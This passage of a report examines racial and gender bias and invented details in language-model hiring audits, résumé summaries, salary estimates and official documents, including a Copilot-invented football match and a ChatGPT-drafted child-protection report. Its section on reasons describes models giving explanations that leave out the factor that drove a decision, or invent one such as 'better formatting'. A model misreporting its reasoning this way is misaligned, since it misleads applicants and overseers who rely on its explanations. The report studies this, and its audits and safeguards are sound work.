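A gap of zero can mean that a model treats everyone alike, but it can also mean that its unfair decisions cancel out. Let b be the number of pairs in which a model accepts only the White applicant, c the number in which it accepts only the Black applicant, and n the total number of pairs. Then:

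average gap = (b − c) ÷ n

share of decisions that change with the name = (b + c) ÷ n

The published counts from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* make it possible to calculate both:

| Model | White accepted only | Black accepted only | Average gap | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 points | 7.4% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 points | 11.7% |

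GPT-oss-120b had no significant race gap, but its decision changed with the name about twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo's. In nearly 12% of pairs, one applicant got an interview and an equally qualified one did not.

Race may not have caused all these changes. The audit had no pairs with two White names of the same gender, so it didn't measure how often decisions change when only the name does. A rejected applicant has a reason to complain either way, since a name shouldn't affect the result, but random errors spread across all applicants are a different problem from a consistent disadvantage for one group.

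Consistent disadvantages can also cancel out across jobs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's threshold so that it recommended women for exactly half of the jobs. They then measured how differently the models distributed men and women across occupations:

dissimilarity = ½ × sum of |share of women's recommendations − share of men's recommendations| over all occupations

Depending on the model, 21% to 38% of the women's recommendations would have to move to other occupations to match the distribution of the men's. In most models, the jobs recommended for women also paid less, by about 9% for Llama-3.1 and 57% for Ministral, but in Llama-3 they paid about 16% more. All these models had an overall gender gap of zero after the adjustment, so an audit that reported only that figure would have missed the sorting by occupation.

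A model can also appear fair because it isn't assessing anyone properly. A program that gave every applicant 80 out of 100 would have no racial gap, but it wouldn't help an employer choose among them. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms and found that several with little apparent bias couldn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

### When a name changes the summary

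The audits above gave the model an applicant's details directly. Many employers instead use one model to summarise a résumé before a person or another model assesses it. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested this process in *Bias in the Tails*, since an applicant's name can affect the decision by changing the summary.

The researchers built 1,073 fictitious résumés from official descriptions of job tasks and matched them with real job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. Four models then wrote 982,656 summaries. Three sentences of each summary had to report facts from the résumé, and a fourth had to explain how well the applicant suited the job.

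The factual sentences hardly changed with the name. The fourth sentence usually didn't change much either, but it sometimes changed a lot. Llama described the same applicant for a chief executive's job as having an "ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under a Black man's name. The second wording reads more like a record of what someone has done than the first, which describes what they could do.

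Gemma and GPT-4o mini then scored each applicant's fit with the job from 1 to 10, based on either the original résumé, the whole summary, or only the summary's fourth sentence. The summaries almost never mentioned the applicant's name, so scores based on them could depend only on the wording.

To measure how often a name would change the decision, Nghiem and colleagues set a pass mark of 6 and compared every pair among the eight versions of an application. If k versions passed, the share of pairs with different decisions was:

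k × (8 − k) ÷ 28

For example, if six versions passed and two failed, 12 of the 28 pairs, or 43%, had different decisions. These are the averages over 5,000 applications summarised by Gemma:

| What the judge read | Different decisions, GPT-4o mini as judge | Different decisions, Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

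The summary's fourth sentence, the evaluative one, made decisions much less stable when used alone. But an employer would normally see the whole summary, which made GPT-4o mini's decisions slightly more stable than the résumé did, and Gemma's slightly less stable. The paper's conclusion that summaries destabilise hiring therefore applies mainly to the evaluative sentence.

The wording did affect the scores in some cases. Nghiem and colleagues looked at the 10% of applications in which the agency expressed in the fourth sentence varied most with the name. Scores for 15.2% of these applications differed by at least two points between names when judges read the whole summary, compared with 7.2% when they read the résumé.

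These differences did not consistently hurt any one group. The judges showed a racial bias when they read the résumés, but it almost disappeared when they read only the fourth sentence. Nghiem and colleagues call the remaining problem "symmetric instability", because the name changes the outcome but no group consistently gains or loses. Names associated with Hispanic and Asian people often appeared in the pairs with the most unusual changes in wording, but they did not consistently receive lower scores.

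Much of the instability appeared even when the name stayed the same. Nghiem and colleagues also ran each request twice with the same name. In 72–88% of the cases where a new name caused an unusually large change in the fourth sentence, repeating the request did too. Changing the name seems mostly to affect applications that were already borderline or hard to summarise. The name probably has some effect of its own, because switching to a name from a different racial group usually produced large changes more often than switching to one from the same group.

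This study comes close to testing every step from stereotype to decision, but it mainly tests emphasis rather than invented facts. It doesn't show what would happen if a model added a foreign degree to a real applicant's summary. The judges were also models, and recruiters may react differently to the same wording.

### When gendered wording changes the salary

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The work history, education and skills stayed the same. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive wording, so a woman might be called "empathetic" and a man "decisive". A sentence about memberships or languages also varied by group.

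Five models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, read every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. Each time they estimated a salary, recommended ten jobs and wrote a short rationale for hiring the person. The design required 1,490,400 requests.

Every model gave men a higher average salary estimate in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Telling a model that it was an expert with fairness training didn't consistently reduce the gap. Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model.

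The main comparison can't show whether the models reacted to the applicant's gender or to the descriptive wording, because both changed together. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models. They combined a man's name, title and pronouns with the women's wording, and vice versa. This separated the two effects:

salary gap = effect of name, title and pronouns + effect of descriptive wording

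Positive figures in this table mean higher salaries for men's names or men's wording:

| Model | Name, ordinary recruiter | Wording, ordinary recruiter | Name, senior expert | Wording, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41% (n.s.) | +1.03% | −0.19% (n.s.) | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45% (n.s.) | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47% (n.s.) | +2.85% |

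The wording had a significant effect in all eight cases, and the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect in four. So gendered wording can lower a model's salary estimate whoever the applicant is. This is more direct evidence of allocational harm than a count of adjectives. It also suggests how a stereotyped letter or summary written by one model could affect another model's decision.

These percentages don't apply directly to generated letters, though, because Keita and colleagues inserted several gendered phrases into every version, whereas the gender differences in the letters ChatGPT wrote from biographies were much subtler. Some of the men's phrases, such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", also suggest a more important job, so a higher salary might be a reasonable response to that rather than a preference for masculine language.

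In every model, rationales for women had a larger share of adjectives about warmth and a smaller share about agency than rationales for men. But the models were often repeating words that the researchers had put in the résumés. When Keita and colleagues removed those words from both versions, the gaps shrank sharply. Some differences remained, such as DeepSeek's larger share of warmth adjectives for women.

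In the experiment with 300 résumés, changing just the name, title and pronouns significantly affected the share of warmth or agency words in the models' rationales in only one of 16 tests, and that result went against the stereotype. The same models gave résumés with men's names significantly higher salaries in four of eight cases. An auditor who read only the rationales would therefore miss the bias in the salaries.

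The models wrote the rationales in separate requests, and the requests for salary estimates didn't include them. So the study shows that wording supplied by researchers affects salary estimates, but it doesn't test whether a model's own rationale affects a later decision.

### Reasons that leave out what mattered

An employer who reads a model's reasoning may still miss a biased decision. The explanation is also generated text, and it can be plausible without mentioning everything that affected the answer. For example, an applicant's name can make a rejection slightly more likely without the model writing that the name mattered.

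Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed an automatic search for such unstated factors. A language model reads some applications and suggests details that might influence a decision. For each detail, the software creates two versions of many applications, one with the detail and one without it, and checks whether the decision changes more often in one direction. Another model checks whether the reasoning cites the detail as a factor. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a factor as unstated if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

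Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

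In hiring, five of the seven models had an unstated preference for women, and five had one for names associated with Black people. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, although the job didn't require Spanish. GPT-3.5 often added Spanish to the résumés it wrote for Hispanic names, and that invented, stereotyped detail could help the applicant if a model like QwQ-32B assessed the résumé.

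The search can find only factors that the first model suggests, and changing one detail may also change others. The hiring test used only one job description, for a software engineer. But Karvonen and Marks also found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions, so the problem doesn't depend on this method.

Models vary in how openly they discuss identity. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In its reasoning about loans, Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. This is more informative than not mentioning it, but a model can still be influenced by a detail it calls irrelevant.

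Some explanations are false as well as incomplete. Castleman and colleagues read the models' reasons for choosing between equally qualified applicants. In some cases, the model acknowledged that the two were equal and then preferred one for "better formatting", although the résumés were formatted alike. In these cases the unrequested invention was the reason for the decision, and a rejected applicant who asked for an explanation could be told it as fact.

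## How invented details pass through people and institutions

A false detail does no harm until somebody acts on it, and several people may have a chance to remove it first. They often miss it because the person who approves a draft is busy and later readers can't tell which sentences a model wrote.

Experiments show that people can follow biased AI advice very closely, but these experiments tested recommendations rather than invented details. Official investigations in England and Australia found false AI-generated statements in documents meant for decision-makers, but neither investigation produced evidence that a racial or gender stereotype shaped what the model wrote.

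### From draft to file

An AI summary might add that an older woman has dementia when her social worker noted only that she had fallen twice. The social worker has met her and could spot the mistake, but after a day of visits may only check that the draft looks roughly right. Dementia is common enough among older people that the word doesn't stand out.

Once the social worker approves the summary, a care manager reads the dementia as a professional's observation and decides what help to offer. Six months later, a colleague prepares a new assessment and copies the medical history from the old one. The diagnosis now appears in two documents, so two sources seem to agree.

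The error survives mainly because the stereotyped detail matches what many people already expect of the group, so they have little reason to check it. If the summary had called the woman a retired astronaut, somebody would probably have asked her about it. Similarly, a recruiter might question a Mexican degree on Emily's résumé but not on María's.

More readers don't necessarily help. If each reader has the same independent chance c of catching an error, then after n readers:

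chance that the error survives = (1 − c)^n

If five readers each have a 30% chance of catching an error independently, the error has a 17% chance of getting past all of them. But that chance is 70% if only the first reader has met the woman and the other four trust that reader's signature.

### Where a gap between groups can arise

A simple calculation separates the steps:

affected decisions = documents × share with an invented detail × share not caught × share where it changes the outcome

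Each share applies to what is left after the previous step. All the numbers in this table are made up. Group A stays the same, and each version of group B changes something different:

| Group | Documents | With an invented detail | Not caught | Changes the outcome | Affected decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 5% | 40% | 10% | 20 |
| B, more documents | 20,000 | 5% | 40% | 10% | 40 |
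| B, more inventions | 10,000 | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40 |
| B, less checking | 10,000 | 5% | 80% | 10% | 40 |
| B, more weight on the detail | 10,000 | 5% | 40% | 20% | 40 |
| B, everything a fifth higher | 12,000 | 6% | 48% | 12% | 41 |

Invented details can affect twice as many decisions about group B as about group A, even if the model invents them equally often for both. Staff might check group B's files less carefully because the inventions sound familiar, or an employer who already doubts an applicant's right to work might care more about an invented foreign job. An auditor who checked only the model's text would miss both problems.

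In the last row, four differences that a small study could easily overlook combine to double the total.

The calculation counts every changed decision, including changes that help the person. For example, an invented second language could win someone an interview. The calculation also treats all inventions as equally serious, so a fuller version would handle each kind of detail separately.

Researchers have measured the second factor best, for example by counting invented sentences in transcripts. They know much less about how many errors people catch, because unnoticed errors leave no record.

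### How far people follow biased advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Employers often rely on human review to prevent the damage this can do. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

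Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well such review works. They analysed 1,526 choices by 528 people in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three applicants to interview. Four of the applicants were similarly qualified men. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth applicant was unqualified, partly to help spot participants who weren't paying attention.

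Candidates' names and their memberships in student and heritage groups signalled their race. ChatGPT-4o generated the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so that the researchers could select four of similar quality for each job.

Everyone did the task four times, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased and completely biased advice in random order. For the moderate bias, Wilson and colleagues copied the average preferences of three real models that match résumés to jobs, or reversed them. Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to favour one racial group. These are the shares of recommendations and choices that favoured White applicants:

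| Advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately for White applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Completely for White applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Completely against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

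When the bias was moderate, people's choices didn't differ significantly from the AI's. When the bias was complete, they resisted slightly but still went along with it 85% to 91% of the time. Even participants who called the advice poor changed their choices because of it.

Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the university that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." But participants in this experiment had little chance to find the bias obvious, because each saw the completely biased advice only once, as a single pair of recommended applicants. They could not see a pattern in one pair, just as a reader could not see one in a single letter for Kelly.

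The results give little support to the idea that people accept output mainly when it matches a stereotype. For high-status jobs, advice against White applicants was about as persuasive as advice in their favor. Participants' scores on an implicit association test and their stated beliefs about race and status didn't help predict their choices either. Taking the association test before the hiring task appeared to shift some choices by about 13 percentage points, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

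A recommendation for one of two unfamiliar applicants contains nothing to surprise a reader, but an unlikely claim about someone's past might prompt the reader to check it. Readers' expectations could therefore matter more for invented details than for recommendations, though this experiment can't show whether they do.

The advice was also easy to follow because the four good applicants were equally qualified, so a participant who couldn't choose between them lost nothing by letting the AI break the tie. Someone with a clear favourite would probably resist the advice more. Most participants weren't professional recruiters, and the researchers excluded 345 choices that included the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended.

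For high-status jobs, completely biased advice moved choices by about 40 percentage points in either direction. That figure is probably far too high for the last factor in the calculation, because a recommendation supplies the whole answer, while an invented detail is only one piece of evidence. The closest evidence on how details affect people is indirect. Image searches slightly widened a gap in people's estimates of workers' ages, and professors rated applicants lower when the applicants' letters used more communal language.

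### Recruiters who improved on the AI's list

People don't always pass on a system's bias. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 real vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a job. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore.

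Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by comparing how often qualified women and qualified men were chosen. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the software did. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the software's recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

These recruiters had much more freedom than the participants in the Seattle experiment, who had five résumés and four minutes. The recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs per job and contacted 23 people. They may have corrected the software's bias just by searching more widely. They probably didn't do it by deliberately adding women, because the database hid names, photographs and gender.

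However, Kaya and Bogers didn't assign jobs at random. Recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so differences between the vacancies may explain part of the result. The software only matched CVs to jobs and didn't write anything about the candidates. Recruiters can correct an unbalanced list by searching further, but that won't reveal a made-up degree in a candidate's summary.

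Wilson and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether people amplify or reduce AI bias as inconsistent. Kaya and Bogers cite a study in which researchers balanced the AI's lists by gender, but bias persisted in some professions because the people choosing had strong preferences of their own.

They also cite an experiment in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention. If that happens generally, better models will help less than one would expect from their error rates. In the made-up example for group A, cutting inventions from 5% to 1% would reduce the affected decisions from 20 to 4. If people then missed 80% of the inventions instead of 40%, 8 decisions would be affected.

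### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without any away fans. The city council's Safety Advisory Group had barred them, largely on the advice of West Midlands Police.

A written police report for the safety advisory group stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated the case for the government. Cooke (2026) reports in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that someone at the force told inspectors the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool, and called it "an AI hallucination".

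The order of events matters because the invented match appeared only after the ban:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October | Police brief the group orally, with no major inaccuracies |
| 10 October | A police letter adds false claims about Maccabi fans' behaviour at a match in Amsterdam |
| 16 October | The group decides to bar the fans |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using the report with the invented match |
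| 6 November | The match takes place without away fans |

The invented match therefore can't have caused the original decision to ban the fans, though it could have helped the police defend that decision. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, or IOPC (2026), says the report of 24 October "underpinned the decision" to ban them, but that could only be true of the decision to keep the ban.

Other AI output may have mattered earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary inquiry's report, states that some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. The police didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies aloud on 16 October, but Cooke notes that the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

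It isn't clear exactly which claims came from Copilot, and people certainly introduced some of the errors. The report stated that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed for the Amsterdam match. Dutch police told inspectors they had used 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 only when discussing a match in Paris. The report also stated that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch police, a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown a Maccabi fan into a canal.

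Several safeguards failed. Some of the material bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match didn't help prepare the report. Senior officers approved it anyway. The advisory group could have compared the claims with public accounts of what happened in Amsterdam, but the Home Affairs Committee found that the group didn't challenge the police enough. One officer told inspectors that the force then based its main media messages on the report.

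When Parliament asked about the invented match, the chief constable didn't know where it came from. In December he attributed it to "social media scraping". In January he said it came from a Google search and that the force didn't use AI. He corrected himself in writing six days later. The committee concluded that he hadn't intentionally misled it, although others in the force already knew about Copilot.

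The IOPC alleges that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. This claim was still an allegation in August 2026. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) describes the inspectorate's final report, published in September, which again links the match to Copilot.

The false claims supported a view that the police already held. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, had affected the force's assessment of Maccabi's fans. He found no evidence that antisemitism influenced its recommendation.

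It is not known whether a stereotype shaped Copilot's output. A made-up match isn't a stereotype in itself. The claims about violence portrayed a group of people as dangerous, but checking whether a stereotype shaped them would require the original query and Copilot's answers to the same query about other clubs' fans.

### A doll in a child-protection report

In the Australian state of Victoria, a child-protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a Children's Court report about a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences against someone other than the child. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, describes what went wrong.

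The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that supposedly showed the parents' care for their child's development. ChatGPT had apparently turned evidence of risk into evidence of good parenting, although it hadn't invented the doll. This was a faithfulness hallucination because the case information contradicted the favorable description.

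A team manager reviewed and signed the report, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the unusual language and the poor risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the errors hadn't changed any decision by the court or the child-protection service.

The report's American spellings and overly elaborate or nonsensical sentences helped to reveal the problem. A model that wrote in the department's usual style could have made the same mistake without leaving those clues.

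The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100. These were cases of suspected use, not necessarily of fabrication. Reviewers often struggled to tell whether ChatGPT or poor professional practice had caused a problem, and sometimes disagreed. The department's logs showed that nearly 900 employees had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, but not what they had typed or copied. None of the other suspected uses seemed to have affected a risk assessment as badly.

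No evidence shows that a stereotype about the family shaped the passage, but one report is not enough to rule it out. OVIC attributes the passage to ChatGPT's failure to understand the context. The passage also did not support an existing view of the parents, since the child-protection service had already judged the child to be at risk and the court had ordered the child removed from their care.

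The passage looks more like the automatic praise in generated reference letters. Another document from the review commended someone's "genuine care and unwavering dedication". If a model gave such praise more readily to some kinds of families, that would be a stereotyped pattern, and it could leave children in those families in danger. An audit study would be needed to find out whether this happens.

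A passage that clashed with the rest of the case lasted about a week in Victoria, while claims that suited the police lasted much longer in Birmingham. This fits the idea that people overlook details they expect. But these are only two cases, outsiders scrutinised them very differently, and somebody eventually caught the error in both. Stereotyped details that nobody questions would never appear in such investigations, so the lack of a documented example is weak evidence that they are rare, and it doesn't suggest that they are common.

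### Back into training data

An invented detail could also influence later models. For example, if people post generated résumés online as samples, a developer may train the next model on them, and that model then learns the previous model's patterns along with those of human writers.

Parts of this loop clearly exist. Developers have trained speech recognition models on Whisper's transcripts. Jobindex trained its software on the responses of people recruiters had contacted, so the recruiters' choices affected what the software could learn. OVIC warned that OpenAI could train its models on what the Victorian worker typed, though this doesn't mean it did. None of these examples shows a stereotyped invention completing the loop.

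Even if it did, the stereotype wouldn't necessarily grow. Let h be the gap between two groups in human writing, G the gap in the current model's writing, and g the share of the next model's training text that comes from the current one. Let a be how much a model widens or narrows whatever gap it learns. Then:

next model's gap = a × [(1 − g) × h + g × G]

If these conditions stay the same and a × g is less than 1, the gap eventually settles at:

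a × (1 − g) × h ÷ (1 − a × g)

With a made-up gap of 10 percentage points in human writing, the results are:

| Generated share of training text | Model narrows gaps by a fifth | Model copies gaps exactly | Model widens gaps by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 10 points | 12 points |
| 30% | 7.4 points | 10 points | 13.1 points |
| 70% | 5.5 points | 10 points | 22.5 points |

Training on model-generated text makes the problem worse only if each model widens the gaps it learns, and then mainly when generated text makes up much of the training data. Sampling at a low temperature can widen the gaps, while safety training and careful data selection can narrow them. In the hiring audits, many later models slightly favoured women and Black applicants. This doesn't suggest that old biases in decisions are growing out of control, but the audits measured the models' choices rather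 than the text they invented.

This path is plausible but has not yet been demonstrated for stereotyped fabrication. Researchers could test it directly by training a series of models, each partly on résumés or letters generated by the previous one, and comparing them with models trained only on human writing.

A false claim about one person or club is unlikely to change a model's general associations, because it is a tiny part of the training text. But it could reappear through search without any retraining. If a report with an invented football match goes online, an AI search tool could find it the next day and cite it as a source.

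## Ways to prevent and catch stereotyped fabrication

Preventing a model from inventing a detail is easier than correcting it afterwards. Once a model has written that a woman has dementia, someone has to notice the claim, doubt it and look it up, and people often don't. The most promising safeguards are therefore giving the model the facts and withholding names it doesn't need, although few studies have tested them directly. Telling the model to be fair is less reliable. Checks on finished text tend to catch either false facts or biased wording, but not both, and the law has a similar gap.

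### Before the model writes

Giving a model facts about the person it is describing leaves it less to make up. In Wan and Chang's audit, the gender gap in ChatGPT's letters was about half as wide when ChatGPT had a biography to use, although the comparison was rough.

The facts given to the model also have to cover what the document is about. If a professor supplies Kelly's grades but nothing about her character, the model has to invent her character, which is where the stereotypes appeared. Three sentences about something Kelly did would probably help more than a full transcript. Even with relevant facts, the model may leave some out. Gemma had complete care records and still omitted diagnoses from women's summaries more often than from men's.

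A prompt can tell the model to write "[not stated]" whenever the notes don't give a fact, such as a date, an employer or a diagnosis. How well this works depends heavily on the model. In the test with made-up bacteria, the models ranged from almost always using the "NA" option to rarely using it. An organisation should test its own model on records with known gaps before relying on the instruction.

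Leaving blanks for missing information works better for facts than for praise, because a letter has no separate field for a quality such as warmth. It also fails if the software around the model doesn't accept blanks. For example, if a case-management form can't be saved without a date of diagnosis, the model will invent one when the date is unknown.

A model can't react to a name it never sees, so an employer could replace "María Hernández" with "Applicant 17", have the model write the summary, and restore the name afterwards. The order matters because when Leininger and colleagues removed names only after the models had written the résumés, the wording already revealed the applicant's gender.

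Removing names may also fail to hide a person's sex or ethnicity, because pronouns, a women's college or membership of a heritage society can reveal them too. Removing all of these details may remove achievements as well. In medicine, sex and ancestry sometimes matter to the diagnosis, so they can't always be removed. An employer that removes names should still keep them in a separate file, because checking whether a process treats groups equally requires knowing who belongs to which group.

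Removing names doesn't stop fabrication. GPT-4o mini also made up birth dates and careers for applicants with no name given. Hiding names should stop a model from inventing different degrees for María and Emily, but it could still give both a false one.

### Fairness instructions

The simplest step to take while the model is writing is to tell it to be fair. Gerszberg and colleagues tested this on seven older models by adding a sentence to their hiring prompts that told the model to uphold "diversity, equity, and inclusion" and evaluate every candidate without bias. In other versions, they asked the model to give reasons, either instead of or in addition to the fairness instruction.

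Neither the fairness sentence nor the request for reasons reliably reduced the gender gaps. Asking for reasons also made the models reject more people of every gender. Hiring fell by 15% or 26% with the ordinary prompt, depending on how the researchers signalled gender, and by 40% or 34% when the prompt already contained the fairness sentence. One version of Llama 2 became up to three times as likely to hire women as men under one of the modified prompts. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when they detect a risk of seeming biased.

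Their way of scoring bias makes the result less conclusive than it looks. For each pair of genders they computed:

bias = 1 − p-value

A p-value depends on the sample size as well as the gap. With about 3,000 answers per gender, a large gap might have a p-value of 0.0001 and a much smaller one 0.04. The scores would be 0.9999 and 0.96, so an instruction that removed much of the gap would appear to have had almost no effect.

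Newer studies found similar results, however. Giving the model the role of an expert with fairness training didn't reliably help in Keita and colleagues' salary test, and telling models not to discriminate didn't prevent bias in Karvonen and Marks's more realistic hiring prompts.

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the model instead of the prompt. They located the directions in the model's internal numbers that correlate with race and gender, and neutralised them while the model ran. This usually reduced the gap in interview rates to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. This is the strongest of these results, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a closed model doesn't have.

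All of these experiments measured decisions. A method that equalises interview rates might also equalise the careers a model invents for people, since both depend on what the model associates with a name, but none of these studies tested this.

### Training a model to leave blanks

Developers can also use preference training to discourage stereotypes. Raters who see only one pleasant letter for Kelly have no reason to mark it down, so the training would have to compare letters for different names and reward the model for giving them the same content.

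Another approach is to punish wrong guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t and award 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, then:

expected score from guessing = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for an answer is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model puts the chance that an applicant studied abroad at 20%, writing it down has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2, so the model should leave a blank. Under ordinary grading, the guess would have an expected score of 0.2 and the blank would score 0.

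Kalai and colleagues designed this for factual errors in general, and it would also remove many stereotyped guesses. But it could make some patterns more lopsided. Suppose a model is 80% confident that José speaks Spanish and 5% confident that Emily does. With the same threshold, guessing about José is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, so the model would still add Spanish to his résumé but not to Emily's. It would invent details mainly about people in the groups for which it has the strongest associations. Training that penalizes wrong guesses therefore needs a second rule, that a person's group doesn't count as evidence about the individual.

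Giving a model better information about groups doesn't reliably help. Zhao and colleagues found that the model kept inventing differences after they gave it real participants' answers.

### Overcorrection

The best-known overcorrection came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images of Nazi-era German soldiers and America's founding fathers as people of several races. Within days, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

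Variety was a reasonable aim for a request such as "a footballer", which leaves the person's race open. The request for a German soldier in 1943 left it less open, but the correction applied anyway. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in text. When Zack and colleagues told it to avoid bias, it added Black patients even for diseases in which it already overrepresented them.

Correcting a model's stereotypes can also create new imbalances or leave a group out. A model taught to avoid assumptions about gender may write gender-neutral animals instead of female ones, as Melanie Walsh suspects happened in children's stories. In hiring, many later models slightly prefer women and Black applicants when résumés are identical.

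A single rule such as "be diverse" can't work for every task. When a user asks for invented content, a developer can reasonably aim for variety or realistic proportions, and should choose between them. A summary of a real person's file is correct only if it sticks to what the file contains, so more variety would mean more errors.

### Tracing claims back to a source

After the model has finished, a reviewer can take each claim in the draft and look for the passage that supports it. For the older woman whose social worker noted two falls, this might produce:

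| Claim in the draft | What the notes contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has fallen twice | "Two falls since Easter" | Supported |
| Has dementia | Nothing | Remove, or ask the social worker |
| Manages her own personal care | "Can't wash without help" | Contradicted |

This check catches additions but not omissions. If the notes also mention that she lives alone and the draft doesn't, every sentence in the draft could still pass. The reviewer also has to list the important facts in the notes and check that each one appears in the draft. For Gemma's care summaries, this second check would have been more useful than the first.

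The source has to be reliable as well. A claim that matches a transcript may still be something Whisper made up, so anything serious should be checked against the recording. West Midlands Police could have caught their invented football match by looking for a report of it.

Tracing every claim takes time, and people often use the model to save time. Entailment software, which estimates whether the source supports a sentence, can do a first pass, but it makes many mistakes on hard cases. *FaithBench* collected summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, and even the best detectors were right only about half the time.

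False alarms are a problem even with a much better detector. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sentences are invented, and the software flags 8 of them along with 5% of the other 990. A reviewer then sees about 58 flags, of which about 50 are false. With roughly six false alarms for every real one, many reviewers will start dismissing flags without checking the sentences, even though the software was meant to make them check.

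Searching for improbable wording instead would miss many stereotyped errors, as Zhang and colleagues' results suggest.

### A swap test, step by step

Tracing shows whether a claim is true, but not whether the model would have written it about someone else. An organisation can test this with its own small audit study, by repeating the task with the name swapped and comparing the results.

Suppose a company suspects that its résumé summaries mention leadership less often for women. It takes a set of real résumés and makes two versions of each, one with a man's name and pronouns and one with a woman's. It runs both versions through the same prompt, model and settings it uses every day. Someone who can't see the names then records whether each summary mentions leadership.

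The company has to decide in advance how many summaries it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number for each gender is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

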